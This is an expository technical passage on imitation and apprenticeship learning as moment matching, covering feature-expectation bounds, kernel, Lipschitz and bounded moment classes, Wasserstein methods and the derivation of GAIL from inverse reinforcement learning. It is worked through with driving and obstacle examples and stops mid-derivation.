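# Moment matching as a framework for imitation and apprenticeship learning

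## Imitation without a known reward, and why matching averages can be enough

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert, who may be a human driver, a robot operator or another program. The decisions are sequential, so each action affects the situation in which the next one is taken. Reinforcement learning addresses the same kind of problem but starts from a reward function, which scores every step, and searches for behavior with a high total score. An imitation learner must also do well by some reward function, but it sees only what the expert did and never the scores.

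Moment matching is one general account of how a learner can imitate an expert without knowing the reward. A moment is the average value of some function of states and actions under a given way of behaving, such as the share of time a car spends in the right lane. If a learner matches the expert's averages for a rich enough collection of functions, it must also earn the expert's average reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, turned this observation into a framework that covers a large family of earlier imitation algorithms. The observation goes back at least to Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which used highway driving as a motivating example. A driver trades off speed, the gap to the car ahead, the choice of lane and many other factors, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel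 and Ng did not believe they could specify those weights with any confidence, whereas demonstrating the driving is much easier.

### The decision process and the imitation gap

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) with values between −1 and 1, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. The transition rule depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. An episode lasts T steps, and T is the horizon. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Running a policy for one episode yields a trajectory, the sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. The performance of a policy is its expected total reward:

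J(π) = E_π[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

The value function V_t^π(s) is the expected reward from step t to the end of the episode when policy π is followed from state s. The action-value function Q_t^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the action at step t is a and π is followed afterwards. The advantage, A_t^π(s, a) = Q_t^π(s, a) − V_t^π(s), is how much better or worse a is than what π would do in that state on average.

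It also helps to count visits. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times in an episode that policy π is in state s and takes action a. Expected reward is then a weighted sum over state-action pairs:

J(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a)

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies heavily on this identity. The policy appears in it only through ρ, and the task only through r, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under every possible reward. Ho and Ermon, like Abbeel and Ng, use an infinite horizon and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but the arguments below carry over with discounted sums.

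π_E is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. The imitation gap is J(π_E) − J(π), where J is evaluated under the true reward, which the learner never sees. The expert need not be optimal, and the gap is negative if the learner does better.

### Why copying actions may not be enough

The most direct approach is behavioral cloning, which treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as its label, and fits a policy by supervised learning. In the simplest version, the learner picks from a class of policies the one that disagrees least often with the recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) starts from this version. Behavioral cloning needs no simulator and no further access to the expert, and it remains the dominant way of learning from logged demonstrations.

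The fit measures error at the expert's states, but the learner has to act in the states it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that after one mistake the learner may face observations unlike any in the demonstrations. Nothing in its training ensures that it acts well there, so one mistake can lead to more. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, with one point for each step of proper driving, and a clone picks a wrong action 1 percent of the time. On a wide road, where a wrong action forfeits one point and the car stays on course, the clone loses 1 point per episode on average. On a road beside a ditch, where a wrong action ends the drive, it loses about 37 points on average, even though the supervised error at the expert's states is the same on both roads.

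The problem persists with larger models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, repeats the warning that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs. How quickly errors grow depends on the setting. Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with a logarithmic loss can avoid much of the dependence on the horizon under stated conditions, whereas *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives examples of exponential error growth even in stable systems. In either case, the error rate on recorded states is only a proxy. The goal is to control the total that the learner's behavior collects over an episode, so it makes sense to compare totals directly.

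### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that somebody can list the things the reward might depend on, without knowing how much each of them counts. The list is a vector of k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as "the car is in the right lane" or "the car is touching another car". The true reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s) with unknown weights w. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected totals of the features over an episode:

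μ(π) = E_π[ φ(s₁) + … + φ(s_T) ]

Because expectation is linear, J(π) = w · μ(π). Everything about the policy that matters for reward sits in k numbers. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the bound on the imitation gap takes one line:

|J(π_E) − J(π)| = |w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖₂

The middle step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. (Abbeel and Ng actually assume that the absolute weights sum to at most 1. That keeps the reward between −1 and 1 and implies a length of at most 1.)

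The unknown weights do not appear on the right-hand side, so a learner can estimate μ(π_E) from the demonstrations and μ(π) from its own runs, then reduce the distance between them without learning w. This helps because behavior alone does not determine a reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations and that their method may never find the true reward.

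The learner also does not have to match the expert state by state. Suppose the expert spends half of every drive in the left lane and half in the right, and the features record only the lane. A learner that picks a lane by coin toss and stays in it for the whole drive has the same feature expectations, and so the same expected reward for any weights on the lanes. Someone who finds this unsatisfactory probably cares about something the features omit, such as variety within a single drive, and would have to add a feature for it.

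### Three lanes of a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng tried the idea in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes, giving 1,200 steps at ten samples a second, and the algorithm then searched for a policy with similar feature averages. In the driving style they labelled "nice", the driver put avoiding collisions first and otherwise preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The lane features, as fractions of all steps, were as follows.

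| | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 |
| Learner | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 |
| Expert minus learner | 0.0421 | −0.0254 | −0.0058 |

Suppose for the sake of the example that the reward depends on these three features and nothing else. The length of the difference vector is √(0.0421² + 0.0254² + 0.0058²) ≈ 0.0495 per step, or about 59 over 1,200 steps. So whatever the weights are, provided their vector has length at most 1, the learner's expected total lies within about 59 points of the expert's, on a scale that runs from −1,200 to 1,200. (The table holds estimates, and the expert's row comes from a single drive. The calculation treats both rows as exact.)

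Dividing the difference vector by its length gives weights of roughly (0.85, −0.51, −0.12). Under those weights the learner falls short by the full 59 points, so no smaller bound can hold for all admissible weights. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, call such a vector a witness, since it is the reward that most clearly shows the difference between the two policies. This witness rewards the left lane and penalizes the other two, which is close to the reverse of the driver's stated taste. With weights of 0, 0.45 and 0.89, which follow the driver's ranking, the learner comes out about 20 points ahead of the expert. The feature gap bounds the loss under the worst admissible reward, and the actual loss can be much smaller or even negative.

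The bound also depends on which weights are allowed. If the absolute weights must sum to at most 1, as Abbeel and Ng assume, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest discrepancy, which is the left lane at 0.0421 per step. The bound then tightens to about 51 points.

The guarantee does not cover a reward that depends on a feature missing from the list. In another of the demonstrated styles, the expert stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The expert and the learner both spent every step in the middle lane, so the distance between them on lane features alone is zero. But the expert was in collision for 72 of 1,200 steps (6.00 percent) and the learner for 65 (5.42 percent). Under a reward that counts collision steps, the two policies differ by 7 points, although a bound computed from the lane features would be zero.

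Abbeel and Ng show that the failure is gradual. If the reward equals w · φ(s) plus a remainder of size at most ε, the extra loss is proportional to ε. With a finite horizon, the remainder can shift each policy's total by at most εT, so it adds at most 2εT to the gap. This bound is reassuring when the features capture nearly all of the reward, but close to useless when an important feature is missing.

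### From a list of features to a class of functions

Nothing in the argument depends on the reward being linear. What it used was that the true reward belonged to a known set, and that the learner agreed with the expert on every member of the set. Let F be any class of functions of states and actions, the moment class, and call its members test functions. Define the distance between the two policies as the largest disagreement that any test function can produce:

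d_F(π_E, π) = sup over f in F of | E_π_E[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] |

("Sup" is the supremum, which is the maximum whenever a maximum exists.) If the true reward r is in F, then r is one of the candidates in the supremum, and therefore

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ d_F(π_E, π)

That is the whole proof. When the distance is zero, the gap is zero for every reward in the class.

Statisticians call this kind of distance an integral probability metric (IPM). For two probability distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference in expectation, sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over a chosen class of functions f. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) note in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that the absolute value can be dropped if the class contains −f for every f in it. For policies, d_F is T times the IPM between the two occupancy measures, after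 dividing each by T so that it sums to 1.

In the linear case, F consists of all functions w · φ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. The supremum then equals ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖₂, the feature gap from the highway example, and the witness is the test function that attains it. If F instead consists of all functions with values between −1 and 1, the result is the total variation distance. Other classes in use include Lipschitz functions (those with a limit on their steepness), neural networks, and balls of kernel functions.

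F does not have to contain the true reward r itself. If it contains only a scaled-down copy, such as r/10, the bound still holds but is 10 times larger. Adding a constant to the reward does not affect the bound, because every episode has T steps and the constant adds the same total to both policies' returns.

A larger F is less likely to leave out the reward, but a class that is too large makes the learner match accidents of the sample. In the extreme, there is a separate feature for every state-action pair, any reward is linear in those features, and the feature expectations are the occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite set of recordings contains no visits to most pairs in a large environment, so a learner that matched the recorded counts exactly could never take an action in a state unless the expert happened to do so while being recorded. I would not expect any general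 rule to settle how large F should be, since that depends on what one already knows about the task.

### The game

Once the class is fixed, the learner's problem is to find a policy for which the worst disagreement is as small as possible. For a class closed under negation:

min over π in Π, max over f in F: E_π_E[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ]

Here Π is the set of policies available to the learner. The problem is a two-player zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent, usually called the discriminator, picks the test function on which the expert and learner differ most. Ho and Ermon write apprenticeship learning in the same form, with costs in place of rewards, and the adversarial imitation methods that followed train a neural network as the opponent.

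Swamy (2021) gives a practical reason for the adversarial form in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*. There are many ways to measure the difference between two behaviors, and it is hard to know which is right without prior knowledge of the task, so the learner minimizes the largest difference that any of them gives. The opponent need not be a separate learning system. For linear features, its best reply is the witness, which Jain and colleagues compute directly from the difference in feature expectations.

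If Π contains the expert's policy, an assumption known as realizability, the value of the game is zero. The learner can make the payoff zero by playing π_E, since every difference then vanishes, and it can never force the payoff below zero, because the opponent can always replace f with −f. If the learner solves the game only approximately, so that no test function separates the two policies by more than ε per step, the imitation gap is still at most εT for every reward in F. When the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, the value may be positive, and its best choice is the policy whose worst disagreement with the expert is smallest.

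## Which functions to match: fixed features, kernels, Lipschitz functions and neural networks

The matching game leaves the moment class F open, and that choice decides what it means for a learner to be close to an expert. Two policies can be identical under one class and as far apart as possible under another. A one-step driving problem is enough to show this. An obstacle stands in the road at position 0. The expert passes it at −1 on half of all drives and at +1 on the other half, while the learner always drives at 0 and hits it. (With one step per episode, an expected total is just an expectation, so d_F is the IPM between two distributions of the car's position x.)

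Swamy and colleagues found something similar in a toy drone task. The expert demonstrated many workable paths around a tree, and a learner that matched only the mean action flew into the tree. Having the expert correct the learner in the states it reached did not help, because the learner still averaged the corrections. The learner got through the forest once the moments rewarded swerving away from trees in either direction.

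### Linear classes and the shape of the weight set

With the single feature x, the expert's average is ½·(−1) + ½·(+1) = 0. The learner's average is also 0, so the distance is zero and the learner has solved its matching problem, even though it drives into the obstacle. With the feature x², the expert's average is 1 and the learner's is 0, so the difference is 1.

When there are several features, the distance also depends on which weights are allowed. If the weight vector can have length at most 1 (a 2-norm ball), the distance is the length of Δ, the vector of feature differences. If the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most 1 (a 1-norm ball), the distance is the largest entry of |Δ|.

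The two balls differ in how they treat redundant features. With the list x, x² and |x|, Δ is (0, 1, 1), so the 2-norm ball gives √2 ≈ 1.41 and the 1-norm ball gives 1. With a hundred copies of x², the 2-norm ball would give 10 and the 1-norm ball would still give 1. Both answers are correct, because the 2-norm ball over a hundred copies of x² contains the reward 10x². Adding near-duplicates to a feature list therefore makes the 2-norm bound cover larger rewards.

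### Kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

The mistake at the obstacle shows up only if the feature list includes x² or a feature like it. Kernels let us match a very long or infinite list of features without writing it out. A kernel k(x, y) is a similarity score that equals the inner product of two feature vectors, one for x and one for y. Each kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions in which evaluating a function is an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. We can take the moment class to be the unit ball of this space, which contains all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1.

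For a distribution P, define the mean embedding μ_P as the average of k(x, ·) over x drawn from P. By linearity, E_P[f] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩. The largest disagreement between P and Q is then

sup over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩ = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Expanding the squared norm leaves nothing but averages of the kernel:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

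Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. So the opponent's search over infinitely many functions reduces to three averages that a program can estimate from samples.

For the obstacle example, take the Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). It equals 1 at distance 0, about 0.607 at distance 1 and about 0.135 at distance 2. Two independent drives by the expert are equally likely to be on the same side or opposite sides, so their average similarity is ½(1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.568. The learner's similarity to itself is 1, and its similarity to the expert is 0.607. The squared discrepancy is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.355, so the discrepancy is about 0.595.

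The witness function for this class is proportional to

h(z) = E_P[k(x, z)] − E_Q[k(y, z)]

which is high where the expert's behavior is denser than the learner's and low where the learner's is denser. In the example, h is −0.393 at the obstacle and −0.039 at the expert's two positions, and the difference between those values is the squared discrepancy again. Its peaks are near ±1.9, well outside the positions where the expert drives. A learner that treated h as a fixed reward and maximized it fully would therefore overshoot. Imitation algorithms avoid this by recomputing the witness after each modest change to the policy.

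*Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018) showed that using a kernel class in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm turns apprenticeship learning into matching two distributions. A linear kernel reduces this to ordinary feature matching. A polynomial kernel of degree d covers moments up to order d, so degree 2 is enough for the obstacle. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

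That property is weaker in practice than it sounds. With a bandwidth of 10 instead of 1, the squared discrepancy in the example falls from 0.355 to about 0.00007, because every function in the unit ball is then nearly flat between −1 and 1. Kim and Park add two Gaussian kernels and set their bandwidths from the data. One bandwidth is on the scale of typical distances among the expert's and the untrained learner's points, and the other is on the scale of distances among the expert's points alone.

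### Lipschitz functions and all bounded functions

A 1-Lipschitz function changes between any two points by at most the distance between them. Using all such functions as the moment class gives the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is also the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. At the obstacle, the learner's mass is all at 0, and half of it must move a distance of 1 to each side, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 1. The test function |x| attains this value.

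The largest class in common use consists of all functions with values between −1 and 1. The function that equals 1 at the expert's positions and −1 at the learner's gives a difference of 2. This is twice the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Some papers leave out the factor of 2, including *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019), which lists the bounded, kernel and Lipschitz classes as possible sets of reward functions.

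The difference between these classes is clearer with a second learner, which tosses a coin as the expert does but passes the obstacle at −0.9 or +0.9.

| Moment class | Learner always at 0 | Learner at −0.9 or +0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of x, weight at most 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of x², weight at most 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 (MMD) | 0.595 | 0.084 |
| 1-Lipschitz functions | 1 | 0.1 |
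| All functions between −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under the bounded class, the second learner is no closer to the expert than the first, since it never occupies exactly the expert's positions. This distance is little use for training, because it does not shrink when a policy moves most of the way toward the expert. The kernel and Lipschitz distances shrink as the learner approaches.

However, the gradual signal relies on the reward being Lipschitz. Suppose the obstacle extends to 0.95 on each side and the penalty for a collision is one point. The second learner then collides on every drive and loses a point each time, although its Wasserstein distance from the expert is only 0.1. The guarantee fails because a penalty that jumps at the edge of an obstacle is not Lipschitz with any constant. If the penalty instead rose steadily from zero at position 1 to one point at 0.9, its slope would be 10 and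 the bound would be 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the learner's loss. Both penalties are in the bounded class.

### What a richer class costs

A learner has recordings of the expert and not the expert's true averages, and this is where large classes become expensive. Write D for the N recorded trajectories, and suppose that some function in F lies within ε of the true reward at every state and action. Since an IPM obeys the triangle inequality,

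J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2εT + d_F(D, π) + d_F(π_E, D)

The term 2εT accounts for the reward lying outside F. Training reduces d_F(D, π), the distance between the learner and the recordings. It does not affect the remaining term, d_F(π_E, D), which is the distance between the expert and the recordings. Enlarging F can lower ε but cannot lower either distance.

For the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1, the sampling error can reach its maximum of 2 per step, however many drives are recorded. If positions vary continuously, a new drive by the expert almost never repeats a recorded position exactly. A function that equals −1 at every recorded position and 1 elsewhere therefore averages −1 on the recordings and 1 on the expert's new drives.

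The kernel class behaves much better. Assume k(z, z) ≤ 1, as for the Gaussian kernel. Averaging k(z, ·) over the steps of one trajectory then gives a vector of length at most 1. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, the mean of N such vectors from independent trajectories has expected squared error at most 1/N, so the expected sampling error per step is at most 1/√N. This bound does not depend on the number of state dimensions, and it holds however the steps within a trajectory depend on one another.

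A fast convergence rate does not guarantee that the discrepancy can be distinguished from sampling error. With 100 recorded drives past the obstacle and a bandwidth of 1, the typical sampling error is about 0.066, compared with a discrepancy of 0.595. With a bandwidth of 10, the error falls to about 0.010, but the discrepancy falls to about 0.009, so chance could produce a gap of that size.

For Lipschitz functions, the dimension matters a great deal. Suppose the expert's behavior is spread evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, and let f(z) be the distance from z to the nearest of n recorded points, measured by the largest coordinate difference. This f is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero at every recorded point. The region within r of a recorded point has volume at most n(2r)^d, which is half the cube when r = ½(2n)^(−1/d). At least half of the expert's behavior therefore lies farther than r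 from every recording, so f averages at least r/2 over the expert's behavior and zero over the recordings. The Wasserstein distance between the two is therefore at least r/2 = ¼(2n)^(−1/d).

In ten dimensions, the Wasserstein error is at least 0.093 with 10,000 points and at least 0.059 with a million, whereas the kernel bound would shrink tenfold with the same increase in data. Sriperumbudur and colleagues found the same contrast in their analysis of IPM estimators, where the kernel rate does not depend on the dimension but the Wasserstein rate worsens as the dimension grows. The lower bound on the Wasserstein error applies when behavior fills the space. Skilled movement usually occupies a set of much lower dimension, and the error depends on the dimension of that set, so the bound is less discouraging for robots than their number of sensors suggests.

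All of these distances are IPMs, which are linear in the test function, so estimating a moment only requires taking an average. Swamy and colleagues contrast this with a common estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of difference between distributions. That estimate involves the expectation of an exponential, which is hard to determine accurately from a few samples.

### Fixed and learned kernels

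Kim and Pineau, in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, used the kernel discrepancy in robot learning to reduce the number of demonstrations and make exploration safer. Kim and Park's algorithm makes fuller use of the closed form. The learner runs its policy and computes a cost at each state-action pair it visits. This cost is the pair's average similarity to the learner's own samples minus its average similarity to the expert's. The learner then takes one policy-gradient step to reduce the cost and collects new samples. The algorithm needs no separate adversarial network, and the discrepancy directly measures how close the imitation is.

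The kernel method was tested on nine simulated control tasks, the largest a humanoid with 376 observation dimensions and 17 action dimensions. Two linear-class methods, both run on raw states and actions, did poorly on the harder tasks. The kernel method came close to the expert with the same inputs, policy networks and optimizer settings, which is fairly direct evidence that the linear methods did poorly because of their moment class. The kernel method did about as well as Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, whose objective is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, when demonstrations were plentiful, and up to 41 percent better when they were scarce.

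A fixed kernel can still be a poor match for the task, as the bandwidth example shows. *Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning* (Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues, 2020) lets the opponent choose the kernel as well. A neural network maps each state-action pair to new coordinates, and the opponent trains this network to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The moment class becomes a union of the function spaces of many kernels. Each kernel still has a closed-form witness, but finding the kernel again requires an adversarial search.

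The wider class brings back the sampling problem. Environment runs are resource-intensive, so it helps to reuse their samples, but repeated kernel updates on the same samples overfit. Yang and colleagues pass every sample through a noisy encoder and penalize the amount of information it retains. This forces the encoder to drop accidental details and keep what most helps to distinguish the learner from the expert. Their results, as a percentage of the expert's mean reward, correlate with the richness of the class.

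| Task | Linear features | Fixed kernel | Learned kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 46 | 84 | 94 |
| Ant | 31 | 87 | 97 |
| Walker | 14 | 73 | 76 |
| Humanoid | 34 | 41 | 86 |
| Humanoid with moving targets | 13 | 40 | 94 |

The last column shows the better of the two learned kernels, a random Fourier kernel. On the half-cheetah and the walker, the learned kernel's advantage over the fixed one is smaller than the spread between runs. The advantage is far larger on the two humanoid tasks, where a hand-set distance between raw coordinates is likely to be least informative.

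### Wasserstein methods

There is no general closed form for the best Lipschitz function, so Xiao and colleagues train a neural network r to approximate it. The network needs some constraint, because multiplying its output by ten multiplies the payoff by ten. They compare pairs of points, y from the expert and x from the learner, and subtract a penalty of (r(y) − r(x) − d(x, y))²/4ε whenever r(y) − r(x) exceeds the distance d(x, y), where ε is a setting of the method. For the original obstacle example, the best multiple of |x| under this penalty has slope 1 + 2ε, and the objective is 1 + ε. A small ε therefore brings the objective close to the true distance of 1, but it also makes the penalty steeper.

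On nine control tasks, this method performed nearly as well as the expert after training on one expert trajectory of about 50 state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon's method needed more than 80 trajectories on Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm moves to a target. The humanoid results got somewhat worse with more data, which Xiao and colleagues tentatively attribute to variance in the expert. They left sample complexity to later work, so the evidence that single demonstrations are enough is only experimental.

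*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses the earth-moving definition of the Wasserstein distance, which needs no test function. The optimal transport plan depends on the whole episode, but the learner needs a reward at every step. The method therefore assigns each new state-action pair immediately to the nearest recorded pair with room left. The average distance moved under this greedy plan is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. For example, if the recorded positions are −1 and +1 and the learner visits 0.1 and then 1.5, the greedy plan sends 0.1 to +1 and must then send 1.5 to −1, for an average distance of 1.7. The optimal plan swaps these assignments, for an average of 0.8.

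The method computes its reward from the demonstrations with a fixed formula, which avoids training an adversary. On six simulated tasks, its final performance was better than that of DAC, an adversarial method, on four, similar on one and worse on Reacher. DAC learned from fewer environment steps on three of the six. With one demonstration, thinned to every twentieth step, the method taught the simulated humanoid to run and scored above 7,000. Other work had counted 5,000 as success, which is the score for standing.

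The objective has a weakness because Dadashi and colleagues compare the recordings with only one episode of the learner at a time. Suppose the recordings hold one pass on each side of the obstacle, at -1 and +1, and a learner that copies the expert perfectly happens to pass at +1. Half of its mass is already in place and the other half has to move a distance of 2, so the cost is 1. A learner that hits the obstacle at 0 also has a cost of 1. The problem arises when the expert varies between episodes, and disappears if each episode is long enough to contain the full range of the expert's behavior.

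Every Wasserstein method also needs a distance between states. Euclidean distance ignores the environment's dynamics, so two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close in coordinates but many steps apart. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first learn a distance by training a value function on a small set of randomly generated states, without actions. They then compute the Wasserstein distance in the value function's latent space. They report expert-level performance on several simulated tasks from one or a few recordings of the expert's states, and better results than earlier Wasserstein methods.

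### Learned features with a closed-form opponent

Another option is to keep the linear class, whose best test function is available in closed form, and learn the features φ. Jain and colleagues do this with successor features, a vector ψ(s, a) of the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s. They train a network to make ψ(s, a) match φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and γ is the discount factor. The expert's totals are computed directly from the demonstrations. Once the witness w is known, w · ψ(s, a) gives the action value under the witness reward, so the policy update needs no further value network. If the features depend only on states, the demonstrations need not include actions, so the method could also learn from video or motion capture.

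The features φ are trained alongside the policy. In a comparison of six ways to learn them, a forward model worked best. It learns features that predict the next state from the current state and action. Fixed random features did well on the quadruped tasks but poorly on the cheetah and walker tasks. Features trained adversarially to distinguish the learner from the expert did well but needed the usual tricks to stabilize training.

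The method's mean normalized return was 16 percent above its competitors' on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration per task. Its performance dropped only slightly when Jain and colleagues used a weaker policy optimizer, while the adversarial baselines did considerably worse. However, the baseline they label moment matching replaces the IPM with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The comparison is therefore evidence that a closed-form opponent works better than that kind of adversarial training, but it doesn't show whether learned features beat a kernel or Lipschitz class.

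Learning the features also doesn't guarantee that they span the true reward. Jain and colleagues expect features that distinguish many behaviors to be rich enough, and their results support this for the tasks they tried. But in the obstacle example, the position x alone is enough to reconstruct the state perfectly, and a learner that matches only x still hits the obstacle. The benchmarks seldom test for this kind of failure. Jain and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Dadashi and colleagues all took their demonstrations from programs trained by reinforcement learning on the task's reward. Such training gives little incentive to pass on the left half the time and on the right the other half, as a group of human drivers might.

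## From apprenticeship learning to adversarial imitation

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the policy's opponent in the matching game is a classifier. GAIL's objective is not an IPM, so the bound J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ d_F(π_E, π) does not apply directly. But Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from a general formula that also yields Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, and the derivation shows where the two methods differ.

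### Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a cost function (a negative reward function) under which the expert does better than other policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a policy with a low total cost. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy these two steps produce.

Their version of IRL has two extra terms. The entropy Ent(π) is the expected total of −log π(a|s) over an episode, which is larger for policies that act more randomly. The penalty ψ(c) is a convex function that discourages some cost functions c and can rule out others. IRL chooses the c that maximizes

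min over π { E_π[ Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ] − Ent(π) } − E_π_E[ Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ] − ψ(c)

The first term is the best result any policy can get under c, so a good c gives every other policy a high cost relative to the expert's. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimizes E_π[ Σ_t c̃(s_t, a_t) ] − Ent(π), where c̃ is the chosen cost.

Ho and Ermon proved that this policy also solves a problem in which no cost function appears. With ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure, it minimizes

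ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − Ent(π), where ψ*(x) = sup over c { Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a) − ψ(c) }

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. It measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are, and the choice of ψ determines how that difference is calculated.

The proof works with occupancy measures instead of policies, because expected cost is linear in ρ. It is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, since an early action changes which states come later. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, because the only constraints on them are linear: no entry is negative, and the visits to each state must equal the arrivals there. Each occupancy measure belongs to a single policy, apart from what the policy does in states it never reaches. (With a finite horizon, the state has to include the time step.) Ho and Ermon also show that entropy is strictly concave in ρ. Now define

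L(ρ, c) = Σ (ρ − ρ_E) · c − ψ(c) − Ent(ρ)

This function is convex in ρ and concave in c. Under those conditions a minimax theorem lets us swap the order of the two players:

max over c, min over ρ of L = min over ρ, max over c of L

The left side is the IRL problem. On the right side, the inner maximum over c is ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) by definition, so the right side is the direct matching problem. Since the two sides are equal, the IRL cost c̃ and the matching solution form a saddle point, and the matching solution minimizes L(ρ, c̃). The reinforcement learning step minimizes the same function, because the terms it leaves out do not depend on ρ. This function is strictly convex in ρ and so has at most one minimizer, which means reinforcement learning and direct matching give the same policy.

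A single choice between left and right shows why the entropy term is necessary. Suppose the expert goes left 70 percent of the time and ψ is zero for every cost. With the entropy bonus, the optimal policy for a cost c chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−c). IRL therefore assigns going right a cost that is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than going left, and reinforcement learning under those costs goes left 70 percent of the time. Without the bonus, a 70/30 mixture is optimal only if both actions have the same cost, in which case every policy is optimal and reinforcement learning could return any of them.

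When ψ is zero everywhere, ψ* is zero if the occupancy measures are equal and infinite otherwise. IRL is then the Lagrangian dual of maximizing entropy subject to ρ = ρ_E, and the costs are the Lagrange multipliers. Older IRL algorithms that solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate cost are a form of dual ascent, which is why they are slow. Exact equality is also the wrong target when the learner has only a few recordings, so a practical method needs a ψ that allows small differences between the occupancy measures.

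Later papers still use the derivation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) applies it to transitions between states, so the demonstrations don't need to include actions. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates it in work on imitation with several agents.

### Apprenticeship learning: a hard limit on costs

For the first choice of penalty, let ψ(c) be zero if c belongs to a class C and infinite otherwise. The conjugate is then

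ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c in C of Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) · c

This is the earlier matching game with costs in place of rewards. If C consists of the functions w · φ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the maximum over C is the distance between feature expectations, and the objective is Abbeel and Ng's plus an entropy bonus.

Syed and Schapire's version of apprenticeship learning instead uses non-negative weights that sum to 1. The maximum is then the learner's largest excess cost on any single feature. This class does not contain the negatives of its members, so the learner can make the objective negative by beating the expert on every feature. However, this approach requires knowing in advance whether each feature is good or bad.

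The entropy bonus can distort the match when C is small. If C limits the cost difference between left and right to 0.5, the learner in the example above goes left only 62 percent of the time. Scaling up all the costs in C weakens the bonus relative to the matching term, and Ho and Ermon recover the original game in the limit.

### GAIL: a soft penalty that leads to a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows a much wider range of costs. GAIL accepts any cost function that is negative everywhere, and charges it according to the costs it gives to the expert's state-action pairs:

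ψ(c) = E_π_E[ Σ_t g(c(s_t, a_t)) ], where g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x)

The charge is lowest when the expert's pairs cost −log 2 ≈ −0.69, and it grows without limit as their costs approach zero. To find the conjugate, take one state-action pair at a time. The terms in −ρ_E · c cancel, which leaves

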